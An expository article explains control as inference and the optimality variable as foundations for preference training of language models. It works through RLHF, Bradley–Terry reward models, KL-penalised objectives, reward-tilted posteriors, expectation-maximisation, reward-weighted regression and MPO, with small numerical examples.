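# Control as inference and optimality variables as foundations for preference optimisation

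## Language models, rewards and Bayes' rule

Control as inference treats decision-making as a problem in probability. It assumes that success has already happened, represents that success with a yes-or-no variable called the optimality variable, and calculates how probable each action is given that success. The usual method is to look for the action with the highest reward. Control as inference came out of planning and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied it to language models and argued that the standard way of training those models on human preferences is an instance of it.

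The argument uses a few ideas from machine learning and one from elementary probability. An example small enough to work by hand can illustrate them all.

### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words: "learning" may be a single token, but more often it is two, "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt x, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole response y with m tokens is therefore a product, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

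π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_m | x, y₁, …, y_{m−1}).

For most purposes, we can ignore the individual tokens and think of π as a long list of complete responses to x, each with a probability.

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function gives a number for how good an action was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the complete response. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for the whole response.

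In ordinary reinforcement learning, a good policy has to look ahead because its actions affect later states. A thermostat's action, for example, changes the temperature it will measure a minute later. The basic language-model setting avoids this complication because the prompt comes from a dataset, the model responds once, and the episode ends. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this makes it a contextual bandit problem, meaning a choice with one step and no later consequences.

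As an example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D. Before any training on preferences, the model produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. This starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. The rewards of the four responses are −2, −1, −0.5 and 0, so the more likely a response is, the lower its reward. The average reward under π_ref is −1.375.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

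Nobody can write down a reward for a helpful answer to an arbitrary question in one line, as an engineer can for a thermostat. A model that has only been pretrained on internet text is also often poor at answering questions. In Lambert's example, such a model may well continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the internet.

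Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known remedy. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers to instructions. They then collect human judgments of its responses and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score well on the reward model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this three-step pattern, needed surprisingly little data. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 example answers for the first step, 33,000 prompts with compared responses for the second and 31,000 prompts for the third. Current recipes still include RLHF, along with many other stages.

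Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to "just say you were busy". Most people could choose immediately, though they might struggle to give either response a score out of ten that they would repeat a week later. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters compare pairs because their scores are inconsistent, and that a reward model is then trained to replace them because human labour is expensive. Murphy adds that people find it easier to say which answer they like than to write a good one. The method was used before chatbots adopted it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Christiano and colleagues trained reward predictors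 in 2017 from human comparisons between short stretches of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robots.

A comparison is not yet a number, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

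where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With the rewards of the example, a rater would choose D over C with probability 0.62, D over B with probability 0.73 and D over A with probability 0.88. The reward model is typically itself a language model, with its final layer replaced or extended so that it puts out one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by reducing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the dataset. If a rater picks D over A, as the rewards lead one to expect, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If the rater picks A, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

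Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every reward does not change the preference probabilities. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between rewards, so the example can assign its best response a reward of 0 and every other response a negative reward.

### Keeping close to the reference policy

The obvious way to use these rewards is to adjust the model to maximise its expected reward. In the example the maximum is 0, and only the policy that always produces D attains it. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that even if r captured human preferences perfectly and D really were the best response, the maximising policy would still produce only D, and the model's probabilities would no longer reflect its uncertainty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the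 expected-reward objective itself.

In practice the rewards are not perfect either. A policy under strong pressure to score well can find responses that the reward model overrates. Lambert's list of symptoms includes repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in a badly wrong answer. For both reasons developers add a penalty for moving away from π_ref, and they measure the movement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses,

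KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. People speak of it as a distance, but a true distance is the same in both directions and KL divergence is not. The sum weights each response by its probability under P, the distribution written first, so a response that P never produces adds nothing, whatever Q does with it.

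The order of the two policies can greatly change the divergence. If the policy that always produces D comes first and the reference policy second, only D contributes to the sum, and the divergence is log(1/0.05), or about 3.00. If the reference policy comes first, the sum also includes A, which the reference policy produces half the time and the other policy never produces. The term for A divides by zero, so the divergence is infinite.

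The effect of minimising KL(P ‖ Q) depends on which of the two distributions a developer can adjust. When the adjustable model comes second, it must keep some probability on everything that the fixed distribution contains. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes ordinary training on text in these terms, since a model that gave zero probability to any passage in its training data would have infinite loss. When the adjustable model comes first, it can drop whole regions with no direct penalty, but it is penalised for putting probability where the fixed distribution has little. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, says that a policy can collapse onto a single cluster of outcomes "without penalty" in this second direction. The first direction is usually called "mode-covering" and the second "mode-seeking". "Forward" and "reverse" are also common,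 but less reliable, because Lambert calls the penalty in RLHF the reverse KL while Zeng and colleagues call the same expression forward.

That penalty puts the new policy first. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard objective, which for a single prompt is to choose the π that maximises

expected reward under π − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

The temperature β sets how heavily divergence from the starting model counts against reward, so a smaller β lets the new model move further away to gain reward. The order of the distributions in the divergence also has a practical advantage, because developers can estimate the divergence by averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities over responses that the new model generates anyway.

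### Bayes' rule on four responses

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For a set of possibilities y,

P(y | evidence) = P(y) × P(evidence | y) / P(evidence).

The first factor, the prior, is the probability of y before the evidence arrives. The second, the likelihood, is the probability of seeing that evidence if y is the case. The denominator, or normaliser, is the sum of prior times likelihood over all possibilities. Dividing by it makes the revised probabilities, called the posterior, add up to 1.

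To apply Bayes' rule, we take the four responses as the possibilities and the success of the response as the evidence. The prior is then the reference policy, and the likelihood is the chance that each response succeeds. We have not yet specified that chance, so we assume it is exp(r). No reward in the example is above zero, so exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and is a valid probability. The success rate is then 13.5% for A, 36.8% for B, 60.7% for C and 100% for D.

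If we draw a thousand responses from the reference policy, about 500 will be A, 300 B, 150 C and 50 D. Of these, about 68 As, 110 Bs, 91 Cs and all 50 Ds succeed, for a total of 319 successes. The posterior probability of each response is its share of those successes.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Product ÷ 0.319 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.212 |
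| B | 0.30 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.346 |
| C | 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.091 | 0.285 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.157 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | Z = 0.319 | 1.000 |

D has tripled its share, and A has lost more than half of its own. B comes out on top, although two responses are better, because it was common to begin with. With a general temperature the last column is

π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

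This is the reward-tilted distribution, and Z(x) is its normalising constant. The table uses β = 1. At β = 0.5 the tilt is stronger: A falls to 0.059 and D rises to 0.323. At β = 2 the tilt is weaker, with A at 0.345 and D at 0.094.

The same distribution solves the penalised reward problem. At β = 1, its expected reward is −0.913 and its divergence from the reference policy is 0.230, so it scores −0.913 − 0.230 = −1.143. The unchanged reference policy has zero penalty and scores −1.375. Always producing D scores 0 − 3.00 = −3.00. No policy scores higher than −1.143, which is log Z = log 0.319. The best score equals log Z because, for each response, the log of the ratio of its tilted probability to its reference probability is r − log Z. The divergence is the average of that quantity under the tilted distribution, so it equals expected reward minus log Z, and subtracting it from expected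 reward leaves log Z.

With four responses, Z takes a few seconds to compute on a calculator, but a real model has too many possible responses. Zeng and colleagues report a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3, which allows more than 10^51 different sequences of only ten tokens. Computing the tilted probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible response. Much of the work on preference training is aimed at avoiding that sum, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

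The prior in the table came from the reference policy and the rewards came from human comparisons, but neither determines that a reward of −2 means a success rate of 13.5%. That number comes from exponentiating the reward. Korbak and colleagues say this is "the standard approach, but there are others", and mention a simple pass-or-fail rule for cases such as a chatbot that must never swear. If we apply a pass-or-fail rule to the four responses, and count a response as a success only when its reward is at least −0.5, Bayes' rule with the same prior and rewards gives A and B a probability of zero, C 0.75 and D 0.25. The choice of the exponential therefore affects what the trained model will produce, and it needs a justification.

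## The optimality variable and two ways to turn reward into probability

To apply Bayes' rule in the four-response example, we needed a success rate for each response, which we got by exponentiating the reward. Researchers in planning first rescaled the reward linearly instead, so that the worst outcome had a success rate of 0 and the best a success rate of 1. Both conversions rank the four responses in the same order, but the best action can differ between them when outcomes depend on chance.

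### Assuming success

The optimality variable, O, is a binary random variable that equals 1 when a response or action counts as a success and 0 when it does not. The likelihood p(O=1 | x, y) is the success rate of response y to prompt x, so the earlier update takes the form

p(y | x, O=1) = π_ref(y | x) p(O=1 | x, y) / p(O=1 | x).

A task with many steps, such as moving a robot arm, has a variable O_t for each time step t, and the calculation sets them all to 1.

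Evidence in Bayes' rule is normally something that has happened, such as a positive result on a medical test. In control, the planner assumes that every step of the robot's movement succeeded before the robot has moved. Shachter and Peot acknowledge this in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (1992) by putting the word "observed" in quotation marks when they set their utility variable to 1. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (2013), write of "artificial observations". Levine, in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), points out that we can delete O and attach a weight to each state and action directly with identical results, but he keeps the variable for clarity.

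Nobody can measure how often a stipulated event occurs, so no experiment could show that response A succeeds 13.5% of the time rather than 20%. Researchers have to justify a likelihood by the decisions it leads to or the calculations it makes possible.

### Success as rescaled reward

In 1988 there were already good algorithms for computing probabilities in belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. An influence diagram adds decisions and a value to such a network. Cooper, in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (1988), showed how to solve the decision problem with the existing algorithms, by replacing the value v with a true-or-false variable V:

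P(V = true) = (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min).

Cooper's example has two possible actions and a hidden condition, which we can think of as two treatments and a disease. Treatment 1 is worth 4 if the patient has the disease and −1 otherwise. Treatment 2 is worth −3 with the disease and 7 without it. Adding 3 and dividing by 10 turns these values into probabilities that V is true: 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. A test result puts the chance of disease at 0.62, so the overall probability of V is 0.51 under treatment 1 and 0.38 under treatment 2. Reversing the conversion gives 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1, which is the expected value of treatment 1. Because the conversion is linear and increasing, the action with the highest probability of V always has the highest expected value.

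Cooper tried each action in turn and compared the results, so the prior probability of each action made no difference. Shachter and Peot assumed the good outcome and asked which decision was then most probable, which is much closer to control as inference. They admit this "may seem surprising", but prove that it also picks the decision with the highest expected utility if every option starts with the same probability.

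A language model's responses do not start with equal probabilities. On the four responses, the linear rule gives success rates of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Multiplying by the reference probabilities and dividing by the total, 0.3125, gives this posterior:

| Response | Reference probability | Posterior, linear rule | Posterior, exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.212 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.346 |
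| C | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.285 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.157 |

B has the highest posterior probability under both rules. They differ most on A, which gets zero probability under the linear rule because it has the lowest reward. But if we add a fifth response with a reward of −10, which the reference policy almost never produces, the scale stretches and A's success rate rises from 0 to 0.8. Its posterior probability becomes 0.46, close to its probability under the reference policy. The exponential posterior barely changes. Stretching the scale doesn't matter if, like Cooper, we only want the best action, but it matters a great deal if we want to sample from the posterior.

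*Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) brought this line of work into learning by mapping a reinforcement learning procedure onto a form of expectation-maximisation. Tasks with many steps remained awkward because rewards add up across steps, whereas the probability of succeeding at every step is a product. Suppose rewards range from −2 to 0, one plan earns −1 and then −1, and another earns 0 and then −2. Both total −2, but under the linear rule the first plan succeeds at both steps with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the second with probability 1 × 0 = 0.

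Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, solved this by requiring only one success. In their model, the task stops at a random time T and only the final step can produce a reward. If the two-step plans are equally likely to stop at either step, each succeeds with probability 0.5, as it should. In general, T has probability (1 − γ)γ^T, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The probability of success is then exactly (1 − γ) times the expected discounted reward, so the same policy maximises both. The model also doesn't require fixing the length of the task in advance.

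### Success as exponentiated reward

The exponential needs no random stopping time, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Both two-step plans succeed with probability e^(−2), or 0.135. Levine's tutorial builds on this property. Its graphical model is a chain of states and actions in which each state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state, and also the probability of success at that step:

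p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)).

Levine grants that this "might at first seem like a peculiar and arbitrary choice" and defends it by the posterior it produces. Given success at every step, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is proportional to its ordinary probability times the exponential of its total reward. If the system has no randomness, the sequence with the highest total reward is the most probable, and the probability of the others falls exponentially as their total reward decreases.

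Earlier researchers exponentiated for other, mostly computational reasons. Bellman's equation, the standard equation of control theory, defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Choosing the best action at each state makes the equation nonlinear and hard to solve. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* (Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya, 2013) explains that Emanuel Todorov found a class of problems in which an exponential transformation of the values makes the equation linear.

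*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) derives the exponential for the same class of problems without a success event. It starts from q, the distribution over a system's possible futures when nobody controls it. A controller can replace q with another distribution p, and the total cost is then KL(p ‖ q) plus the expected cost R of the states visited. The p that minimises this total is q exp(−R)/Z, and the minimum is −log Z. This is the penalised reward problem from the four-response example, with q in place of the reference policy and costs in place of negative rewards.

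In one demonstration, the controller has to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The solution gives equal probability to moving the first block left or right, since the two routes are equally good.

Toussaint (2009), in *Robot Trajectory Optimization using Approximate Inference*, used a binary success variable and set its probability of success to exp(−cost), noting that earlier work had made this probability proportional to reward or utility. Toussaint chose the exponential for convenience. Engineers often use costs that grow with the square of an error, and the exponential of a negative square is a bell curve, for which exact formulas exist. The algorithm worked well on a simulated humanoid robot with 39 degrees of freedom. In one reaching task it needed about 3.5 seconds, against 6.0 for an established method called iLQG, and produced equally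 good trajectories.

The exponential gives a fast algorithm, which is a good reason to use it but does not show that success rates are exponential in reward. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) describe two widely used planning methods that differ only in how they turn reward into probability. One uses the exponential, while the other, the cross-entropy method, counts a plan as a success if its reward is above an arbitrary threshold. Still, the exponential has become so standard that *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes control as inference as a view that "encodes costs as exponential likelihoods". Some researchers have also tried to derive the exponential from axioms.

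### Why the rewards cannot be positive

exp(r) can only be a probability if r is zero or less. A reward of 1, for example, would give a response a success rate of 2.72 and a failure rate of −1.72. Levine gives two solutions. If the rewards have a maximum, we can subtract it from all of them. This multiplies every success rate by the same constant, which cancels when we divide by Z. Alternatively, we can treat exp(r) as a weight instead of a probability. We don't need a weight for failure, because the calculation always assumes success.

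Weights suit language models better because a reward model's output usually has no fixed upper limit, and nobody can check every possible response to find the highest score. The exponentiated-reward likelihood therefore only requires p(O=1 | x, y) to be *proportional* to exp(r(x, y)/β).

This also means that A's 13.5% success rate tells us little by itself. If we subtract 5 from all four rewards, A's success rate falls to 0.09%, but its posterior probability stays at 0.212. The posterior depends only on the ratios between success rates. At β = 1, D is 7.4 times as likely to succeed as A, whatever constant we subtract.

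### A gamble that separates the rules

So far each response has had one fixed reward. Now suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed reward of −1 and a gamble that gives a reward of 0 or −4 with equal probability. The gamble's average reward is −2, so it is the worse choice for an agent that maximises average reward.

An action's success rate is now an average over its possible outcomes. Under the linear rule, rewards of 0, −1 and −4 become success rates of 1, 0.75 and 0. The certain reward of −1 has a success rate of 0.75, which is higher than the 0.5 for the gamble between 0 and −4. Under the exponential rule, the gamble has the higher success rate, at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e^(−4) ≈ 0.509, compared with e^(−1) ≈ 0.368 for the certain reward.

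Taking logarithms puts the exponential rule back on the scale of rewards, where the certain reward scores −1 and the gamble scores −0.675. In general, the linear rule ranks actions by their expected reward, E[r], and the exponential rule ranks them by log E[exp(r)]. Toussaint had already noted that maximising the exponential success rate is not in general the same as minimising expected cost. By Jensen's inequality, log E[exp(r)] is never below E[r], and the two are equal only when the reward is certain, so the exponential rule in effect adds a bonus for risk.

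The bonus can outweigh almost any bad outcome. If we change the gamble's bad outcome from −4 to −100, its average reward falls to −50, but its score falls only to log 0.5 = −0.693, which is still higher than the certain option's −1.

If exp(r/β) replaces exp(r), the preference for the gamble disappears once the temperature β is above about 1.64, and the ranking approaches the one by expected reward as β grows. Lower temperatures increase the bonus.

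Levine traces the problem to what we infer from success. If we learn that an agent gambled and succeeded, we should conclude that it was probably lucky. In this example, the probability that the coin landed on the good side rises from 0.5 to 0.98. This inference is correct under Bayes' rule, but it is a poor basis for a plan, because deciding to gamble does not change the coin's odds. An agent that plans with the exact posterior behaves as though it had some control over the world as well as its own actions.

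In the problems that Kappen and colleagues study, the controller can change the probabilities of outcomes, and the KL term penalises that change, so the same formula is correct there. It is wrong only when someone applies it to randomness that no action can influence.

### Levine's repair

Levine's remedy is to rule out the inference about luck. Among distributions that change only the policy and keep the world's dynamics fixed, we look for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. This is variational inference, a standard technique that approximates a posterior by the best member of a restricted family when exact inference is infeasible.

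With the coin fixed at even odds, the gamble is valued at its average reward, −2. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its *expected* reward. If both actions have equal prior probability, the rules compare as follows at β = 1.

| Rule | Score of the certain −1 | Score of the gamble | Posterior probability of the gamble |
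|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Exponential, exact posterior | −1 | −0.675 | 0.58 |
| Exponential, after Levine's repair | −1 | −2 | 0.27 |

The repaired policy still gambles about a quarter of the time, because it balances expected reward against staying close to the initial policy. If the agent starts with no preference among actions, staying close to the initial policy is the same as rewarding randomness. Levine calls the result maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

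The repair works, but it weakens the claim that control simply *is* inference. Exact conditioning on success gives 0.58. Getting 0.27 requires a restriction that does not come from Bayes' rule, and we add it because we already know what a sensible decision looks like. Levine calls the repair "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the probabilistic model, then shows that it is a direct application of variational inference. When the system has no randomness, conditioning on success cannot imply good luck, so the exact posterior and the repaired policy coincide.

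### Tool calls and noisy graders

Writing text has no randomness of this kind. A language model samples each token, but the token completely determines the next state. If a reward model gives the finished response a fixed score, the exact posterior is the reward-tilted distribution and the repair changes nothing. The gamble therefore does not affect the equivalence that Korbak and colleagues describe between penalised training and Bayes' rule in single-turn text.

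Tools make outcomes depend on chance again. Suppose a model can answer a question from memory, for a reward of −1, or call an unreliable search tool, which leads to a reward of 0 half the time and −4 otherwise. This is the same gamble as before. Suppose also that the reference policy calls the tool half the time, and that β = 1.

The result depends on the training method. One option is reinforcement learning that runs the real tool and applies the KL penalty only to the text the model writes. This maximises average reward minus the penalty, which is Levine's repaired objective, and would ideally produce a model that calls the tool 27% of the time. A developer could instead collect many transcripts, weight each one by the exponential of its reward, and retrain the model on the weighted collection. Among the transcripts with tool calls, the lucky ones would carry nearly all the weight, and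 the model would learn to call the tool 58% of the time. To avoid this, the developer could run the same call many times and average the rewards before exponentiating.

A noisy grader causes the same trouble even without tools. If a grader's scores for one response are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, exponentiating each score separately is equivalent to adding σ²/(2β) to the response's average reward. At β = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 this bonus is 1.25, so a response with erratic scores would do as well as a consistently graded one whose average is 1.25 higher. Averaging ten scores before exponentiating cuts the bonus to 0.125. A reward model that always returns the same number for the same text gives no such bonus, although that number may be wrong.

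### Uncertainty about the environment

The coin in the gamble is random, but the agent knows the odds. In many problems the agent doesn't know the odds and can learn them only by acting. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the framework in Levine's tutorial ignores this kind of uncertainty, and that the resulting algorithms can fail on very simple problems.

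Their main example has N actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Each remaining action pays slightly less than 1. An agent that will face the problem many times should try action 2 once. If it pays 2, the agent should keep choosing it. If it pays −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with action 1 and never needs to try action 2 again. The average loss is therefore 1.5.

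Soft Q-learning, the framework's standard algorithm, uses only the current estimate of each reward. That estimate is 0 for action 2, the lowest of any action. With 100 actions, a temperature of 0.2 and a reward of 0.999 for every other action, the algorithm would try action 2 about once in 15,000 attempts. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the algorithm's average loss grows in proportion to the number of actions even at the best temperature, and typically grows exponentially.

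They compare it with Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 in which the agent draws one possible world at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that world were real. Thompson sampling's average loss here is 2, however many actions there are. It also has a binary optimality variable, but there O = 1 means that an action is the best one available. The agent has a degree of belief about that, which evidence can change. Under the exponentiated-reward likelihood, the "probability of optimality" is generally not closely related to any such belief.

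O'Donoghue and colleagues propose K-learning as a remedy. It keeps the exponential but applies it to each reward the agent considers possible before averaging over the agent's uncertainty. At a temperature of 0.2, action 2 then scores 1.86, well above the certain reward of 1, and the agent chooses it 43% of the time. The average loss is at most 2.2.

K-learning was first derived from a risk-seeking utility function, and its score is the same log E[exp(r)] that favoured the bad gamble. The bonus for uncertainty is useful here because trying action 2 once resolves the uncertainty permanently, whereas an agent learns nothing by betting on a coin again, since each flip is independent.

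The same failure appears in DeepSea, a test in which an agent moves down a square grid whose only positive reward is in the bottom right corner. To reach it, the agent must go right at every step and receive a small penalty each time. Thompson sampling and K-learning still worked as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not. The pattern was the same when the agents used small neural networks.

O'Donoghue and colleagues partly answer their own objection. They say that algorithms from the framework can perform extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty, and are often easy to implement and to combine with neural networks. Millidge and colleagues likewise say that such algorithms often outperform their non-stochastic counterparts. K-learning also shows that the exponential can accommodate uncertainty about the environment if the model includes that uncertainty.

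The objection matters less for a language model trained against a fixed reward model, because the developer can score any response on request and the scores do not depend on what the policy tried earlier. It matters more when developers keep collecting human judgments during training. A response with an uncertain reward may then be worth showing to a rater to find out how good it is, but a likelihood built on a single estimate of r(x, y) does not include the value of that information.

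## Expectation-maximisation and maximum a posteriori policy optimisation

Bayes' rule gives the probabilities a policy should have once we assume success, but we can't set a neural network's probabilities directly. We can only adjust its parameters, and each adjustment changes the probabilities of many responses at once. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method for fitting models with hidden quantities, turns these posterior probabilities into a training step. Given the heights of a crowd of adults and children, for example, EM alternates between estimating how likely each person is to be a child and refitting the two height distributions using those estimates. In control as inference, we treat success as observed and the response that led to it as hidden.

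### A lower bound on success

If we leave out the prompt x to save space, a policy π succeeds with probability

p(O=1) = Σ_y π(y) p(O=1 | y).

This is 0.319 for the reference policy in the four-response example, and training should raise it. EM does so with the help of a second distribution over responses, q. By Bayes' rule, p(O=1) equals π(y) p(O=1 | y) / p(y | O=1) for every response y. If we take logarithms, add and subtract log q(y), and average over responses drawn from q, we get

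log p(O=1) = Σ_y q(y) log [π(y) p(O=1 | y) / q(y)] + KL(q ‖ p(· | O=1)).

KL divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right, called the evidence lower bound, never exceeds log p(O=1). Under the likelihood exp(r/β), this bound equals the expected reward under q divided by β, minus KL(q ‖ π). Multiplying it by β gives the KL-penalised reward objective of preference training, with q as the new model and π as the reference policy.

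The E-step holds the policy fixed and chooses the q that makes the KL term zero, which is the posterior. In the first round, q(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) p(O=1 | y). When a program can check answers, p(O=1 | y) is 1 or 0, and the E-step keeps only the correct ones.

The M-step holds q fixed and adjusts the policy. Only the term Σ_y q(y) log π(y) in the bound depends on the policy. Maximising it is weighted maximum likelihood, which is ordinary training on text with some examples weighted more than others.

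*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) credits Neal and Hinton with showing in 1998 that both EM steps increase the same objective. Here that objective is the bound, which equals log p(O=1) after the E-step. The M-step then raises the bound or leaves it unchanged, and the new log p(O=1) is at least as high as the new bound. A full round therefore never lowers the probability of success, even if the M-step stops well short of the best policy.

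### One round by hand

Suppose the policy can represent any distribution over the four responses, and β = 1. We start with q equal to the reference policy.

| Stage | Lower bound | KL(q ‖ posterior) | log p(O=1) | p(O=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.375 | 0.232 | −1.143 | 0.319 |
| After the E-step | −1.143 | 0 | −1.143 | 0.319 |
| After the M-step | −0.913 | 0.191 | −0.722 | 0.486 |

The E-step sets q to the reward-tilted distribution. The M-step copies it into the policy, and the success rate rises from 32% to 49%.

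A second round starts from the new policy and multiplies by exp(r) again, which is equivalent to a single update at β = 0.5. In general, k rounds at temperature β give the same policy as one update from the reference policy at β/k. After ten rounds, D has 98% of the probability. Running EM to convergence causes the distribution collapse that the KL penalty was supposed to prevent.

Standard preference training avoids this by keeping π_ref as the prior throughout, which amounts to one E-step. In robotics, moving the prior each round is usually fine, because the engineer wants the best action and does not need the starting policy once training ends.

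### From payoffs to a limit on KL

Dayan and Hinton mapped EM onto the relative payoff procedure, which Hinton had published in 1989. The procedure can change the policy's parameters a lot in one step and does not follow a gradient, but they found conditions under which it always increases the average reward.

That result concerns average reward, but EM with an exponential likelihood raises the average of exp(r/β). In the earlier choice between a certain reward of −1 and a gamble on 0 or −4, if the policy starts at even odds and we weight individual outcomes, one round of EM raises the probability of gambling to 58%. The success rate rises from 0.439 to 0.450, as EM guarantees, but the average reward falls from −1.5 to −1.58.

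In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) transformed the reward with an exponential for a practical reason. They wanted a robot arm to learn which motor commands would produce a desired movement of its hand. Their reward penalised large commands and had no lower limit, so they could not rescale it linearly to between 0 and 1. They needed a transformation that was never negative, preserved the ranking of rewards and had a finite integral. An exponential satisfies these conditions, but so do many other functions.

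When the policy is Gaussian with a mean linear in its features, the M-step becomes a weighted least-squares regression from states to actions, with each recorded action weighted in proportion to its transformed reward. Peters and Schaal also refitted the temperature every round, setting it to the weighted average cost of the recorded actions. As the policy improves and costs shrink, the temperature falls, so small differences in cost still affect the weights. Refitting the temperature made learning four times as fast in a one-dimensional example. A simulated three-joint arm learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of training, with commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. A simulated seven-joint arm took six hours and traced the figure about as well, though its commands were further from optimal.

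In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) derived exponential weights without using a success event. They worried that a policy that jumps to the best action seen so far discards most of the information in the data, so they maximised expected reward subject to a limit ε on the KL divergence from the observed distribution of states and actions. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for exceeding the limit, multiplies the old policy by an exponential of each action's estimated advantage, with the multiplier as the temperature.

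The optimality variable is therefore optional here, as it was for Kappen and colleagues. The exponential comes from measuring change by KL divergence, so anyone who doubts the exponential can question the choice of KL. This derivation also carried over to language-model training, where *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty to relative entropy policy search and MPO, among others.

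### How MPO works

Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, or MPO, combines these ideas with deep neural networks. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind built it for multi-step tasks, where the value of an action depends on what happens later. Each iteration has three parts.

First, MPO learns a Q-function, Q(s, a), which predicts the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. MPO trains a neural network to estimate this function from a buffer of past experience, so it needs far less new data. Much of that experience comes from older policies, and MPO uses an existing algorithm, Retrace, to correct for the difference between those policies and the current one.

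The Q-function also puts Levine's repair into practice, because it averages over the environment's randomness before MPO exponentiates anything.

The second part is the E-step. For each state in a batch, MPO samples several actions from the current policy, scores them with the Q-function without executing them, and gives each a weight proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β). The E-step is only partial, because Q measures the expected return from taking one action and then following the old policy.

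MPO sets the temperature automatically. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that rewards and KL divergence are on arbitrary relative scales, which makes a fixed β hard to choose. They fix a limit ε on the average of KL(q ‖ π_old) instead, and find β by minimising the dual function

g(β) = βε + β E_s[log Σ_a π_old(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)].

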